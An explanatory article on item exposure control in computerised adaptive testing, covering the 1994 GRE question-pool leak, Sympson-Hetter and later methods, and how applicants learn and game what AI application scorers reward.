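# Item exposure control in adaptive testing and its use for AI systems that score applicants

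## How adaptive tests and AI scorers work, and what applicants can learn from each

Item exposure control is a group of methods for limiting how often each question, or item, appears in a computerised adaptive test. The test chooses each item from a pool, based on the person's answers so far. Many people are tested from the same pool over weeks or months, so early test takers can pass items on to later ones. Test makers therefore cap the use of the items chosen most often, and they replace the pool before coaching schools can learn it.

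Some organisations that receive thousands of applications have an AI scorer read them first. An AI scorer is an automated system, now usually a large language model with written instructions, that returns a score or a decision. Applicants can learn what it rewards, a problem related to the one in testing. Whether the testing methods help here depends on how closely this learning resembles memorising test items.

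*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces adaptive testing to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905 and dates its spread into large admissions tests to the 1990s. In the United States, adaptive tests now also help license nurses, pharmacists and emergency medical technicians.

### The adaptive testing loop

Before a test goes live, its makers try the items out on a sample of people and estimate the statistical properties of each one. The test itself then runs as a loop, which Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, describes in roughly these steps:

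1. Estimate the person's ability. With no answers yet, the estimate usually starts at the average.
2. Choose, from the items this person has not yet seen, the one that is most informative at the current estimate.
3. Present the item and score the answer.
4. Update the ability estimate.
5. Stop if the test has reached its set length, or if the estimate is precise enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

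To say which item is "most informative", the test maker needs a model of how people answer. A common choice is the two-parameter model, which Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, use in the following form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a right answer and exp is the exponential function. The person's ability is θ (theta), on a scale that test makers usually set so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a person whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. Someone whose ability is one unit above b succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2, so an answer to the second item is better evidence of whether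 a person's ability is above or below b. Multiple-choice tests often add a third parameter for lucky guesses.

In the simplest method, the ability estimate is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If a person gets an item of difficulty 0 right and an item of difficulty 1 wrong, both with a = 1, the estimate is 0.5, halfway between the two difficulties. This method gives no finite estimate while the answers are all right or all wrong, so many programmes begin with a Bayesian estimate that pulls the early values towards the average.

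Item information measures how much an item reduces the uncertainty about a person's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is greatest where P = 0.5, that is, where the item's difficulty matches the person's ability. An item that the person will almost certainly get right, or almost certainly get wrong, adds next to nothing. The information from separate items adds up, and the total gives the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true ability:

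standard error = 1 / √(total information)

After the two answers in the example, the total information is only 0.47 and the standard error is about 1.5, which is larger than the gap between an average person and a very good one. A standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25. The test can reach that total with 25 items that give 1.0 each or 100 items that give 0.25 each, so test makers want the loop to pick the best item every time to keep the test short.

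### Why the loop overuses a few items

Discrimination enters the information formula as a square. At θ = b, where P(1 − P) is 0.25, an item with a = 2 gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 and an item with a = 1 gives 0.25. The advantage persists even when the sharper item is a poor match in difficulty:

| Distance between ability and item difficulty | Information, a = 2 | Information, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
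| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

An item with a = 2 gives more information than a perfectly matched item with a = 1 as long as its difficulty is within about 1.3 units of the person's ability. If abilities follow a normal curve, a single a = 2 item of average difficulty therefore gives more information than any a = 1 item in the pool for about four in five test takers, and the weaker items may never be used. Errors in the trial data make the skew worse because, as Fink and colleagues point out, the rule favours items whose discrimination the makers have overestimated.

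Starting every test at the same point concentrates item use further. If everyone begins at the average ability estimate and the rule always selects the single best item, everyone gets the same first item. The second is one of two, depending on the first answer, and the third is one of at most four. An applicant who learns from a few friends how their tests began can therefore predict much of the opening of their own.

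The exposure rate of an item is the share of test takers who see it. The test overlap rate is the average share of items that two randomly chosen test takers have in common. For tests of equal length, the overlap rate is the sum of the squared exposure rates divided by the number of items in a test. Because the exposure rates are squared, a few heavily used items can raise the overlap rate even if most of the pool is rarely used.

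Simulations show how unevenly a test uses its item pool when it always picks the most informative item. Han simulated 2,000 people taking 20-item tests from a pool of 400, and more than half the pool went unused. Lim and Han (2025), in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, simulated 50,000 people and a pool of 360 items, with rules that kept the subject matter balanced. The most-informative rule left 35.6% of the items unused, while 10.3% had exposure rates above 30%. The overlap rate was 33.6%. The average test had 33.7 items, so perfectly even use would have made both the overlap rate and each item's exposure rate about 9%. Han notes that this uneven use is why working tests rarely apply the rule in its pure form.

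Overusing items does harm once people come to a test already knowing some of them, a condition called item preknowledge. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) explains that known items become easier than their recorded difficulty, which pushes ability estimates up. The items most likely to leak also carry the most weight in the score, because the two-parameter model weights each answer in proportion to the item's discrimination.

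### The 1994 GRE case

Exposure became a practical problem in December 1994 with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for entry to American graduate schools. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the GRE, had introduced an adaptive version in November 1993. ETS gave the paper test four times a year, with new questions each time, but it offered the computerised test almost every day and reused some questions from one day to the next. About 100,000 of the roughly 420,000 people who took the GRE in 1994 took it by computer.

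Kaplan, the largest test preparation company in the country, sent employees to take the adaptive test and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times, in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), reported that 20 went, and Deseret News, in *testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994), reported "about 20". The federal judge in the lawsuit that followed, Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, counted 22. According to his chronology, Kaplan's GRE director, Jose Ferreira, and three others took the test in August, three more between late October and mid-November, and fifteen around the start of December. ETS had switched to a second pool of questions at the beginning of October, so only the last eighteen saw questions from that pool.

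Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions from their reports. Kaplan estimated that it had collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test. If both figures are right, the pool held fewer than 300. This result is unsurprising. If an item has exposure rate r, the chance that at least one of n independent test takers sees it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For eighteen people, that is 85% for an item with an exposure rate of 0.1 and over 99% for an item at 0.3. A team of that size will see most of the frequently used items in any pool, and is limited by how many its members can remember.

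Kaplan presented its list to ETS in the second week of December. ETS suspended the computerised test for the last week of the month and offered it in fewer weeks through August 1995. It began rotating pools in January and sped up the writing of new ones. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, breach of contract and fraud.

Kaplan said it had performed a public service. It said its customers had heard that lists of questions were going round, that it wanted to see what a few people could put together by talking to friends, and that it never passed the questions to students. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, replied that there was no evidence of compromised results and that coaching firms "have a special motivation to wish that computer-based testing would go away", since year-round testing obliged them to run more classes. In February 1995 an ETS spokesman told The Daily Pennsylvanian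 that there had been "no chance" of cheating by memory, but he also promised more pools and hundreds more questions.

Motz accepted that Kaplan had proved its point about reappearing questions. In May 1994 ETS had assured a committee of the New York State Senate that it used many pools at once, when it had used a single pool for nearly a year. But he found that some of Kaplan's statements to the press appeared untruthful, including the claim that there had been no organised plan, and he thought a trial might show that Kaplan wanted to discredit adaptive testing until its own courses were ready. He sent the copyright claim to trial and dismissed the others. The parties settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to reproduce ETS questions again, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998). It conceded that some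 of its actions were inappropriate but not that they were illegal. It also stated that it had never had evidence of any student cheating, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*.

The case established that a small group could collect the questions in a pool, but left open whether any students had done so. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an organisation critical of standardised testing, draws on court papers in which ETS test developers warned, a year before the launch, that groups would memorise parts of the pool and combine them. One developer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule this out. Cole conceded under oath that in November 1994 "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage. ETS had planned to drop the paper GRE in 1997 but postponed this to 1999. Education Week (1999)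 reported that the test was available only on computer by the end of that year.

### How an AI scorer works

An AI scorer consists of a model, a prompt containing its instructions, and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and sometimes the marks for each. Unlike an adaptive test, it has no item pool. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a typical design for screening résumés. Software collects the application, prepares its text, and gives it to the model with the job requirements and screening rules. The model returns a judgment in the form the organisation has specified. The system files the judgment, and a recruiter or an automatic rule acts on it. Even where a recruiter formally decides, the score can determine which applications get a careful look.

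An AI scorer's results depend on the form of judgment it is asked to make. Roy and colleagues had four language models judge 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six ways: a yes-or-no decision, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a rubric with a verdict on each qualification, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of several. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did, and choices between candidates changed with the order in which the résumés appeared. Since the same model can score differently under different instructions, an applicant has to learn how it behaves in the particular setup being used.

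AI scorers are also used outside hiring. Language tests have long used automated scoring for essays and recorded speech, and by 2026 some universities and academic conferences had also started using language models to help read application essays and submitted papers. Such work is open-ended and has no answer key. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that measurement specialists would treat the machine as one more rater, whose severity, fairness and agreement with other raters someone has to demonstrate. An adaptive test's estimate comes with a standard error, but a language model's score of 78 does not, so the organisation has to work one out by scoring the same submissions repeatedly and with different scorers.

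### What is secret and what is public

An adaptive test keeps its items secret, and each item has an answer key fixed before the test begins. A person who learns an item in advance can look up or work out the answer. Most other information about the test can be public. Peh and colleagues describe how secure testing programmes usually publish their frameworks, specifications and evidence of validity, and withhold only the live items and the keys.

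With an AI scorer the positions are reversed, so the task is public and the scoring rule is hidden. Anyone can read the job advertisement, essay question or call for papers, and applicants write their answers at home with as much time and help as they like. Part of the scoring rule is in the prompt and the rubric, which the organisation could publish. The rest depends on what the model learned in training, which nobody has written down, including the organisation. Applicants have to infer the rule from examples.

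Applicants have two sources of examples. They can compare submissions that the scorer has already judged, their own and other people's, and see what the successful ones share. They can also practise on a similar model, since anyone can give a commercial chatbot a job advertisement and a résumé, ask for a score out of 100 and try another version. This practice costs almost nothing, and the organisation has no record of it. Scorer exposure is how much applicants can learn from both sources together. It is the counterpart of an item's exposure rate, but it can't be measured simply by counting appearances.

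A remembered test item is exact knowledge, but it helps an applicant only if that item comes up, and the test maker can remove the advantage by retiring it. A rule inferred about an AI scorer is uncertain, because a rejection gives no reason and a habit found in one model may be absent from another. But a correct rule applies to every submission that AI scorer evaluates, even if the essay question changes. Later evidence on rewriting shows that AI scorers do have such habits.

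This second kind of learning has also occurred in testing. In October 1993 ETS tried out a new type of GRE question called "pattern-i.d.". Ferreira, Kaplan's new GRE director, found a way to answer these questions without using the problem-solving skills they were meant to measure. Kaplan showed the method to ETS, and ETS withdrew the question type. No item had leaked, and limiting the exposure of individual items would not have helped, because the method worked on any question of that type. An applicant who discovers what raises an AI scorer's ratings is in much the same position as Ferreira was.

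### Gaming and genuine improvement

Memorising a test item almost never makes someone better at what the test measures, so a test maker can try to prevent all of it. AI scorers are less simple, because some of what applicants learn about them improves their applications. A nurse who finds out that a hospital's scorer checks for an intensive-care certificate may go and earn one. Another may already hold the certificate but have forgotten to mention it. Both scores should rise, since one nurse is now better qualified and the other's application now lists the certificate.

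Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Measurement theory has an older term for the effect, construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something other than the attribute, or construct, being tested. Peh and colleagues take the term from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who also named the special case in which the irrelevant factor makes a task easier for people without the skill. Test-wiseness and cheating are the standard examples. Another is a résumé that gains ten points because the applicant reworded the same jobs and dates in phrases a model scores highly.

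What counts as gaming depends on the construct, the quality the scorer is meant to measure, so the organisation has to draw the line before anyone can measure gaming. Clear writing is one of the things a newspaper should look for in a reporter. It is mostly irrelevant to a warehouse job, and if a scorer gives points for it there, anyone with a good editor can game the score. Many cases fall between these two, and people can reasonably disagree about them. For example, a better-organised research proposal may reflect a better-organised researcher or just the use of a better chatbot.

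A practical way to check an AI scorer is to hold the qualifications fixed, change everything else, and see whether the score changes. Roy and colleagues built their résumés this way, giving each one a known pattern of qualifications and varying the names separately. They also had fifteen specialists review the job descriptions and the intended order of the candidates. A good scorer should change its score when the qualifications change, but not when only the names or wording do.

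The distinction also limits how much an organisation should hide. A testing programme can fully describe what it measures and still keep its items secret, because the two are separate. An AI scorer's criteria, however, are part of its scoring rule. Publishing them shows dishonest applicants which claims to make, but hiding them to prevent gaming leaves honest applicants unable to tell which qualifications to mention or acquire.

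## Methods that limit how often each test item is used

Exposure control changes the rule by which an adaptive test picks the most informative item. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, point out that the original rule risks leaks and also wastes money, because the programme has paid to develop items that it never uses. Many methods address only one of these problems, so a test maker who limits the most-used items may find that much of the pool still goes unused.

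### Choosing at random among the best items

The simplest methods choose items partly at random. In the 5-4-3-2-1 method, which McBride and Martin published in 1983, the test draws the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the top four, the third from the top three and the fourth from the top two. From the fifth item onwards, it always gives the most informative item. The method assumes that people's answers differ enough by then for the test to give them different items.

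In simulations of the 5-4-3-2-1 method, the tests remain very similar. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) reports results that Chang obtained in 1998 for 30-item tests from a pool of 360. With no control, at least one item went to everyone, and two test takers had 37.1% of their items in common on average. The 5-4-3-2-1 method cut the highest exposure rate from 100% to 72%, but the overlap rate fell only to 36.4%. An item that is not drawn at one step stays in the pool and is often still among the best at the next, so many people receive it a little later.

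The randomesque method, which Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989, draws every item at random from a fixed number of the most informative items, for example the top six. This spreads use further, but an item's chance of being used still grows with each step it stays in the group. If an item stays in the group of six for five steps in a row, the chance that the person receives it is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%.

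The size of the group therefore matters a great deal, and Georgiadou and colleagues note that test makers can find a good size only by trial and error. They review studies by Davis in which groups of six kept exposure and overlap under reasonable control, but groups of three did not. A variant by Lunz and Stahl draws from all items whose difficulty is within 0.1 of the target, so the group size depends on how many such items the pool holds.

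The progressive method, from Revuelta and Ponsoda (1998), in *A comparison of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing*, starts with a large random component and reduces it as the test goes on. In its simplest form the test gives every unused item the score

(1 − s) × R + s × I

and presents the item with the highest score. Here s is the share of the test that the person has completed, I is the item's information at the current ability estimate, and R is a random number between zero and the information of the best available item. At the start s is 0 and the choice is entirely random. Halfway through, chance and information count equally, and near the end information decides almost alone.

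The method uses this order because early ability estimates are poor. An item that is highly informative at an estimate of 0 may be of little use for someone whose ability turns out to be 1.5, so choosing the first few items at random loses little information. Since every item has a real chance of appearing early, the method also leaves few items unused. It doesn't guarantee that any item will stay below a given exposure rate.

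### The Sympson-Hetter method

At a military testing conference in 1985, Sympson and Hetter presented a method that explicitly limits how often each item is used. Stocking (1993), in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT*, still described randomisation as the popular strategy and Sympson-Hetter as the less well-known one. Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, called methods of the Sympson-Hetter type the industry's de facto standard.

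The method separates selecting an item from administering it. The usual rule selects the most informative item, and a random draw then decides whether the person actually sees it. The two probabilities multiply:

P(administered) = P(administered given selected) × P(selected)

The test maker can't easily change P(selected), which depends on the pool, the selection rule and the abilities of the people taking the test. But the test maker can choose the first factor on the right, the item's control parameter k, so that the product does not exceed the cap, the highest exposure rate the programme will accept.

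Suppose the cap is 0.20 and the rule selects an item for 80% of people. The item's control parameter, k, must then be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so that a quarter of those people see the item. An item that the rule selects for 15% of people is already below the cap, so its k is 1.

In the live test, each choice takes three steps:

1. The rule selects the most informative item still available to this person.
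2. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is no greater than k, the person sees the item. If it is greater, the computer sets the item aside for the rest of that person's test and returns to step 1.

Setting the item aside gives each person only one chance of receiving it, however many times it would have ranked first. This keeps those chances from building up, which is a weakness of the randomesque method.

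The control parameters are hard to find because capping one item increases the use of others. Every test still needs its full number of items, so the exposure rates of the whole pool always add up to the test length. In the example, 60% of people no longer see the first item and each needs a replacement. Suppose they all get the same second item, which the rule had already selected for a different 15% of people. The rule now selects it for 75%. With k = 1 its exposure rate would be 0.75, so it needs a new parameter of 0.20 / 0.75, or about 0.27. Many people then need a third item instead, whose parameter may also have to change, and so on through the pool.

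Test makers therefore find the parameters by repeated simulation. They simulate several thousand tests, count how often the rule selects each item, reset every k and simulate again, until the highest exposure rate stops changing. Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp (2009), in *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing*, cite an estimate that 10 to 12 rounds may be enough, and used 25 in their own study. Even then, the highest exposure rate slightly exceeds the cap, because each round calculates k from the previous round's selection rates, which shift once the new parameters take effect. With a cap of 0.25, the highest exposure rate in their simulations was 0.268.

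The parameters are also valid only for the item pool and population in the simulation. If the test maker adds or removes items, or if stronger candidates start taking the test, the selection rates change and the test maker has to repeat the whole process. Barrada and colleagues point out that a leak can also change the rates, because it inflates ability estimates and the rule then selects harder items more often than the simulation predicted.

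### Separate limits for each ability level

An item can stay under a cap on the overall exposure rate and still be used very heavily within a small group. For example, an item with a difficulty of 2 is informative mainly for very able people. About 5% of test takers have an ability above 1.64. If 90% of them see the item and nobody else does, its overall exposure rate is 4.5%. Sympson-Hetter with a cap of 0.20 would leave it unrestricted (k = 1). But a coaching school that specialises in applicants to the most selective courses would hear about this item from almost every client.

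Chang's simulations show signs of this problem. With Sympson-Hetter and a pool of 720 items, two tests shared about 10% of their items on average, but the most similar pair shared 25 of their 30 items. With a pool of 360, the most similar pair shared only 18.

In 1995, Stocking and Lewis of ETS proposed dividing the ability scale into levels and giving each item a separate control parameter at each level. The test maker finds each parameter by simulating people of that ability. During the test, the computer uses the parameter that matches the person's current ability estimate. The cap then applies within every level, so an item can't be shown to 90% of the strongest group just because few other people see it. In Chang's simulations, this conditional method reduced the worst case in the larger pool to 15 shared items.

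The method takes more work to set up. A pool of 400 items with 11 ability levels needs 4,400 parameters, and the number of simulation rounds grows in proportion to the number of levels. Stocking and Lewis reported another weakness in 2000. The simulations set the parameters for people's true abilities, but a live test can use only estimates. Someone with a true ability of 2 may spend the first few items at an estimate of 0.5 and receive items meant for that level. As a result, the exposure rates at each true level miss their targets. Stocking and Lewis found that setting the parameters by estimated ability solved part of the problem.

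Also in 1995, Davey and Parshall made each item's parameter depend on which items the person has already seen. This reduces the chance that the same items appear together in many tests. In Chang's study, the method gave lower overlap rates than Sympson-Hetter, but not as low as Stocking and Lewis's method gave in the larger pool.

### Updating the limits during live testing

Several later methods avoid the preliminary simulations by counting how often each item appears in the live test. The most direct is Revuelta and Ponsoda's restricted method. Before each person starts, the computer checks every item's exposure rate so far and removes any that have reached the cap. An item returns once its rate falls below the cap.

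Withholding an item until its exposure rate falls below the cap enforces the cap exactly, but makes the removals predictable. Suppose the cap is 25% and, without exposure control, everyone would receive a certain item. The first person gets it, which puts its exposure rate at 100%. The rate falls below 25% only after the fifth person, so the item next goes to the sixth person, then the tenth and the fourteenth. Other popular items follow the same cycle, so every fourth person takes what is in effect an uncontrolled test.

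The item-eligibility method of van der Linden and Veldkamp keeps the running counts but adds a random draw. Before each test, the computer decides for every item whether it will be available to this person. The probability that an item is available comes from two counts:

P(available) = cap × E / A, or 1 if that is smaller

E is the number of test takers so far for whom the item was available, and A is the number who received it. Until someone has received the item, its probability stays at 1.

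The rule follows from the same logic as Sympson-Hetter. The probability that an item is available, multiplied by A / E, the share of people who receive it when it is available, should equal the cap. Suppose the cap is 0.25 and, after 1,000 test takers, an item has been available to 400 people and 300 of them have received it. Its exposure rate is 0.30, which is too high. The probability that it is available to the next person is therefore 0.25 × 400 / 300 = 0.33, lower than the 0.40 share of test takers to whom it has been available so far. If only 200 of the 400 had received it, the exposure rate would be 0.20 and the probability would rise to 0.50.

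This is a simplified version of the rule. Van der Linden and Veldkamp use the rule with shadow tests, a technique for meeting detailed content requirements. Before each item, the computer assembles a complete test that meets all the requirements and includes the items already given, then presents the best unused item from it. If too many items are unavailable, such a test may not exist. The computer then makes all items available to that person, and the full formula corrects for these cases. Van der Linden and Choi (2020), in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, replace this step with a large penalty on unavailable items, so the computer uses one only when it can't otherwise build a valid test. They also adapt the method to control exposure by ability level when the person's ability is uncertain.

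Van der Linden and Veldkamp tried the method on a pool from the Law School Admission Test, which held 353 separate questions and shared passages. They simulated 50-item adaptive tests with 433 content rules and a cap of 0.25 on exposure rates. Without exposure control, 38 questions and passages exceeded the cap, and their average exposure rate was 0.70. With the method, no question or passage exceeded the cap by more than 0.01. The rates stabilised quickly. After 1,000 simulated test takers, nearly all were within one percentage point of their values after 10,000.

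If a programme's counts start from zero, exposure control is unstable for the first several hundred test takers. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest simulating about 1,000 tests before launch so that the counts start from reasonable values. Van der Linden and Choi later changed the starting procedure and made the exposure rates respond faster to feedback.

Barrada and colleagues compared the restricted and eligibility methods with Sympson-Hetter by simulating 25-item tests from pools of 500 items. They counted overlap among all test takers and, separately, among people four places apart in the queue. The results for a cap of 0.25 were:

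| Method | Highest exposure rate | Overlap, all test takers | Highest overlap among every fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.748 | 27.3% | not reported |
| Sympson-Hetter | 0.268 | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| Restricted | 0.250 | 19.3% | 27.3% |
| Item eligibility | 0.254 | 19.3% | 19.5% |

They recommend the eligibility method, though the overall differences are small. The comparison gave Sympson-Hetter an advantage because they had calculated its parameters for the exact population they simulated. In a real programme the population changes over time, and the two methods that keep counting how often items are used can adjust.

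They also warn against stopping the updates once the exposure rates look stable. They used a version of the rule that starts from each item's previous probability instead of the count E. The exposure rate of a popular item settled within 1,000 test takers, but its probability of being available kept swinging through all 5,000. A programme that stopped updating would keep using whatever probabilities the items had at that moment.

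### Why a cap alone does not spread use

All the methods with a cap in the table bring the overlap rate down to about 19%, although perfectly even use of the pool would give 5%. The overlap formula explains the gap. It squares each exposure rate, r, because r² is the chance that two randomly chosen people both see the item. If L is the test length, then

overlap rate = (1 / L) × (sum of r² over all items)

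Chen and colleagues derived the formula by counting all pairs of tests. Its result is slightly too high when there are few tests, so a test maker who relies on it will be more cautious than necessary.

If a pool has 400 items and each test uses 20, using all items evenly gives each an exposure rate of 20 / 400 = 0.05. The squared rates add up to 400 × 0.0025 = 1, and dividing by the test length gives an overlap rate of 1 / 20, or 5%. If the test uses only 100 of the items, each exactly at a cap of 0.20, the rates still add up to 20. But the squared rates now add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4, so the overlap rate is 20%. Two test takers share four items on average instead of one, and 300 items go unused.

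A second version of the formula separates the effect of pool size from that of uneven use. With n items in the pool,

overlap rate = L / n + (n / L) × (variance of the exposure rates)

The first term is the 5% overlap that even use would give. The second is the overlap that uneven use adds, which is zero in the first case and 15 percentage points in the second. For admissions tests, a guideline by Way (1998) limits the overlap rate to 15%. Chen and colleagues calculate that meeting this limit takes a pool with at least 6.7 times as many items as the test, even if every item is used equally often, and that in practice a test maker also has to control the variance.

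If no exposure rate exceeds the cap, the overlap rate can't exceed it either, because each r² is at most the cap times r and the rates add up to L. But the overlap rate can still be close to the cap. In Barrada and colleagues' simulations, a cap of 0.25 gave an overlap rate of about 19%, and a cap of 0.15 gave about 13%.

Chang's results show what happens when a test maker buys more items and leaves the cap alone. The tests had 30 items and the Sympson-Hetter cap was 0.10:

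| Method | Overlap, 360 items | Overlap, 720 items |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| 5-4-3-2-1 | 36.4% | 33.6% |
| Sympson-Hetter | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| Stocking and Lewis, by ability level | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Perfectly even use | 8.3% | 4.2% |

Doubling the number of items made practically no difference with Sympson-Hetter. At a cap of 0.10, about 300 items are enough to fill every 30-item test, and the rule does not require using weaker items beyond those. Capping by ability level did better, probably because each level needs its own set of about 300 items and different levels favour different difficulties, so together they use much more of the pool.

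Caps bring some unused items into use. Chen and colleagues report another simulation, with 20-item tests drawn from 360 mathematics items, in which a Sympson-Hetter cap of 0.20 reduced the unused share of the pool from 63% to 22% and the overlap rate from 26% to 10%. However, the simulated test takers were spread evenly from very weak to very strong, which by itself calls for items of every difficulty. Real test takers cluster around the average, so the same items suit many of them. Zhuang and colleagues say more generally that Sympson-Hetter may not increase the use of rarely shown items.

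Some methods therefore control the spread of exposure rates directly. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* (Chen and Lei, 2005) extends Sympson-Hetter to limit the variance of these rates as well as their maximum. A later version, *Controlling item exposure and test overlap on the fly*, updates the parameters during live testing, without prior simulations. Thompson's targeted exposure control (2002) finds the items that are acceptable for the person, then favours those the test has used least. In a comparison that Georgiadou and colleagues review, it was the only one of three methods that used every item.

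Another solution is to combine a cap with the progressive method, so that the cap limits how often popular items are used and the random component brings in the rest. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* tested this combination against randomesque selection, Sympson-Hetter and no control. The combined method used almost all the items in the pool and had the smallest overlap. The other three used about 52% or less of the large pool and 80% or less of the small one.

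### Saving the sharpest items for last

Chang and Ying (1999) went back to the cause of uneven use, which is that the information formula favours highly discriminating items. Their method, a-stratified selection, takes its name from the discrimination parameter a. It works as follows:

1. Sort the pool by discrimination and divide it into groups, or strata.
2. Divide the test into the same number of stages.
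3. In the first stage, give items only from the stratum with the lowest discrimination, and move up one stratum at each stage.
4. Within a stratum, choose the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

With 400 items, four strata and a 20-item test, each stratum has 100 items and supplies five to every test. The average exposure rate is therefore 0.05 in every stratum, so highly discriminating items are used no more often on average than less discriminating ones.

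The order also makes good use of the sharp items, which lose their advantage when their difficulty is far from the person's ability. Early in the test, the ability estimate may well be two units off, so a blunt item is a reasonable choice. By the last stage, the estimate is close enough for a sharp item to be worth using.

Using the strata equally doesn't ensure that the items within each one are used equally. If every test starts at the average ability estimate, everyone gets the same first item, the one in the lowest stratum whose difficulty is closest to average. Parshall and colleagues found extreme overuse of some items and added a rule that makes an item temporarily unavailable, or "freezes" it, once its exposure rate passes a target. Leung, Chang and Hau combined the strata with Sympson-Hetter for the same purpose, since overuse persists when the pool is small compared with the test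 length.

If items with high discrimination also tend to be hard, the lowest stratum lacks hard items and the highest lacks easy ones, so some people get items badly matched to their ability at each stage. Chang, Qian and Ying (2001) solved this by first sorting the pool into blocks of similar difficulty and then dividing each block by discrimination, so that every stratum covers the whole range of difficulty. In their simulations, this improved both exposure control and accuracy compared with the original method.

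Drawing equally from all strata can also leave too few sharp items for the end of the test, when they are most useful. *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019) discusses a refinement that takes more items from the upper strata and fewer from the lower ones. In the example above, a test might take three, four, six and seven items from the four strata instead of five from each. Average exposure rates would then range from 0.03 to 0.07, which is modestly uneven, but the test would be more precise.

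*Multiple maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* replaces the single cap on how often an item can be used with several caps that apply at different points in the test. A programme can then be strict early on, when careful item selection gains least, and more lenient later.

### Recent stochastic methods

Stochastic selection gives every item a probability of being chosen and then draws one at random. In 1990 Thomasson and Drasgow raised each item's information to the fourth power and used the results, with an upper limit, as selection weights. Georgiadou and colleagues found no published studies of how well this worked. Since 2024 researchers have returned to the approach, partly because it suits large online tests.

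Duolingo's online English test, which has thousands of short vocabulary items, provides one example. *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test adds random noise to each item's estimated discrimination before calculating the item's information. The test then gives the item with the highest calculated information. Each server can do this independently, whereas the eligibility method requires all servers to share one set of running counts.

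Duolingo tried the method on its practice test in early 2023, with thousands of people in each group. The most common item of each type accounted for between 0.56% and 1.1% of the items of that type that people saw. Since each test included 18 items of one type and nine of the other, roughly 9% to 13% of test takers saw the most common item. But the noise level applies to the whole pool, so the company could reduce the exposure of one item only by adding noise to all of them.

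Its successor adds a control for each item. In Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to

w × (expected information)^β

The exponent β applies to the whole pool and sets how strongly the test favours informative items. If one item has twice the expected information of another and both have the same weight w, they are equally likely to be chosen at β = 0. The more informative item is twice as likely to be chosen at β = 1 and 16 times as likely at β = 4. As β grows, the method approaches the original rule of always choosing the most informative item. The weight w, between 0 and 1, works like a Sympson-Hetter parameter and can lower an individual item's chance of being chosen.

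The weights limit the use of popular items, and β brings neglected items into use. The test maker first runs repeated simulations to find weights that keep each item within its cap, then adjusts β until enough of the pool is in use. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the highest exposure rate within any ability group was about 6%, below the 10% limit. The highest overall rate exceeded its target by between 9% and 24%, so the weights hold a cap only approximately, as in the original Sympson-Hetter method. Item use was about as varied as if 300 of the 595 items had been used equally often.

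The method can also introduce new items without a separate trial. It predicts an item's difficulty and discrimination from features such as how common the word is, and treats these predictions as uncertain. At each step it draws provisional values from the plausible range, a technique called Thompson sampling. A new item sometimes gets a high draw and appears in a test, which provides data about it. Until there is enough data, the item counts less toward the score. In the simulations, this increased the exposure of vocabulary-in-context items whose difficulty and discrimination were uncertain, and left overall pool use about the same. The simulated answers came from the same statistical model that the method uses, which favours the method because real people's answers won't fit the model as well.

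Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, propose a version with no parameters to tune. For each item, they calculate the expected entropy of the ability estimate after the person answers it. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty, so more useful items have lower expected entropy. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(−expected entropy).

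Simulations tested the stochastic method on personality and attitude questionnaires and on scales that measure people's ability to work. On a 120-item questionnaire, the rule of always choosing the most informative item used only eight different items in 100 simulated five-item sessions, and 25 when each session had 20 items. The stochastic method used all or nearly all the items at every test length.

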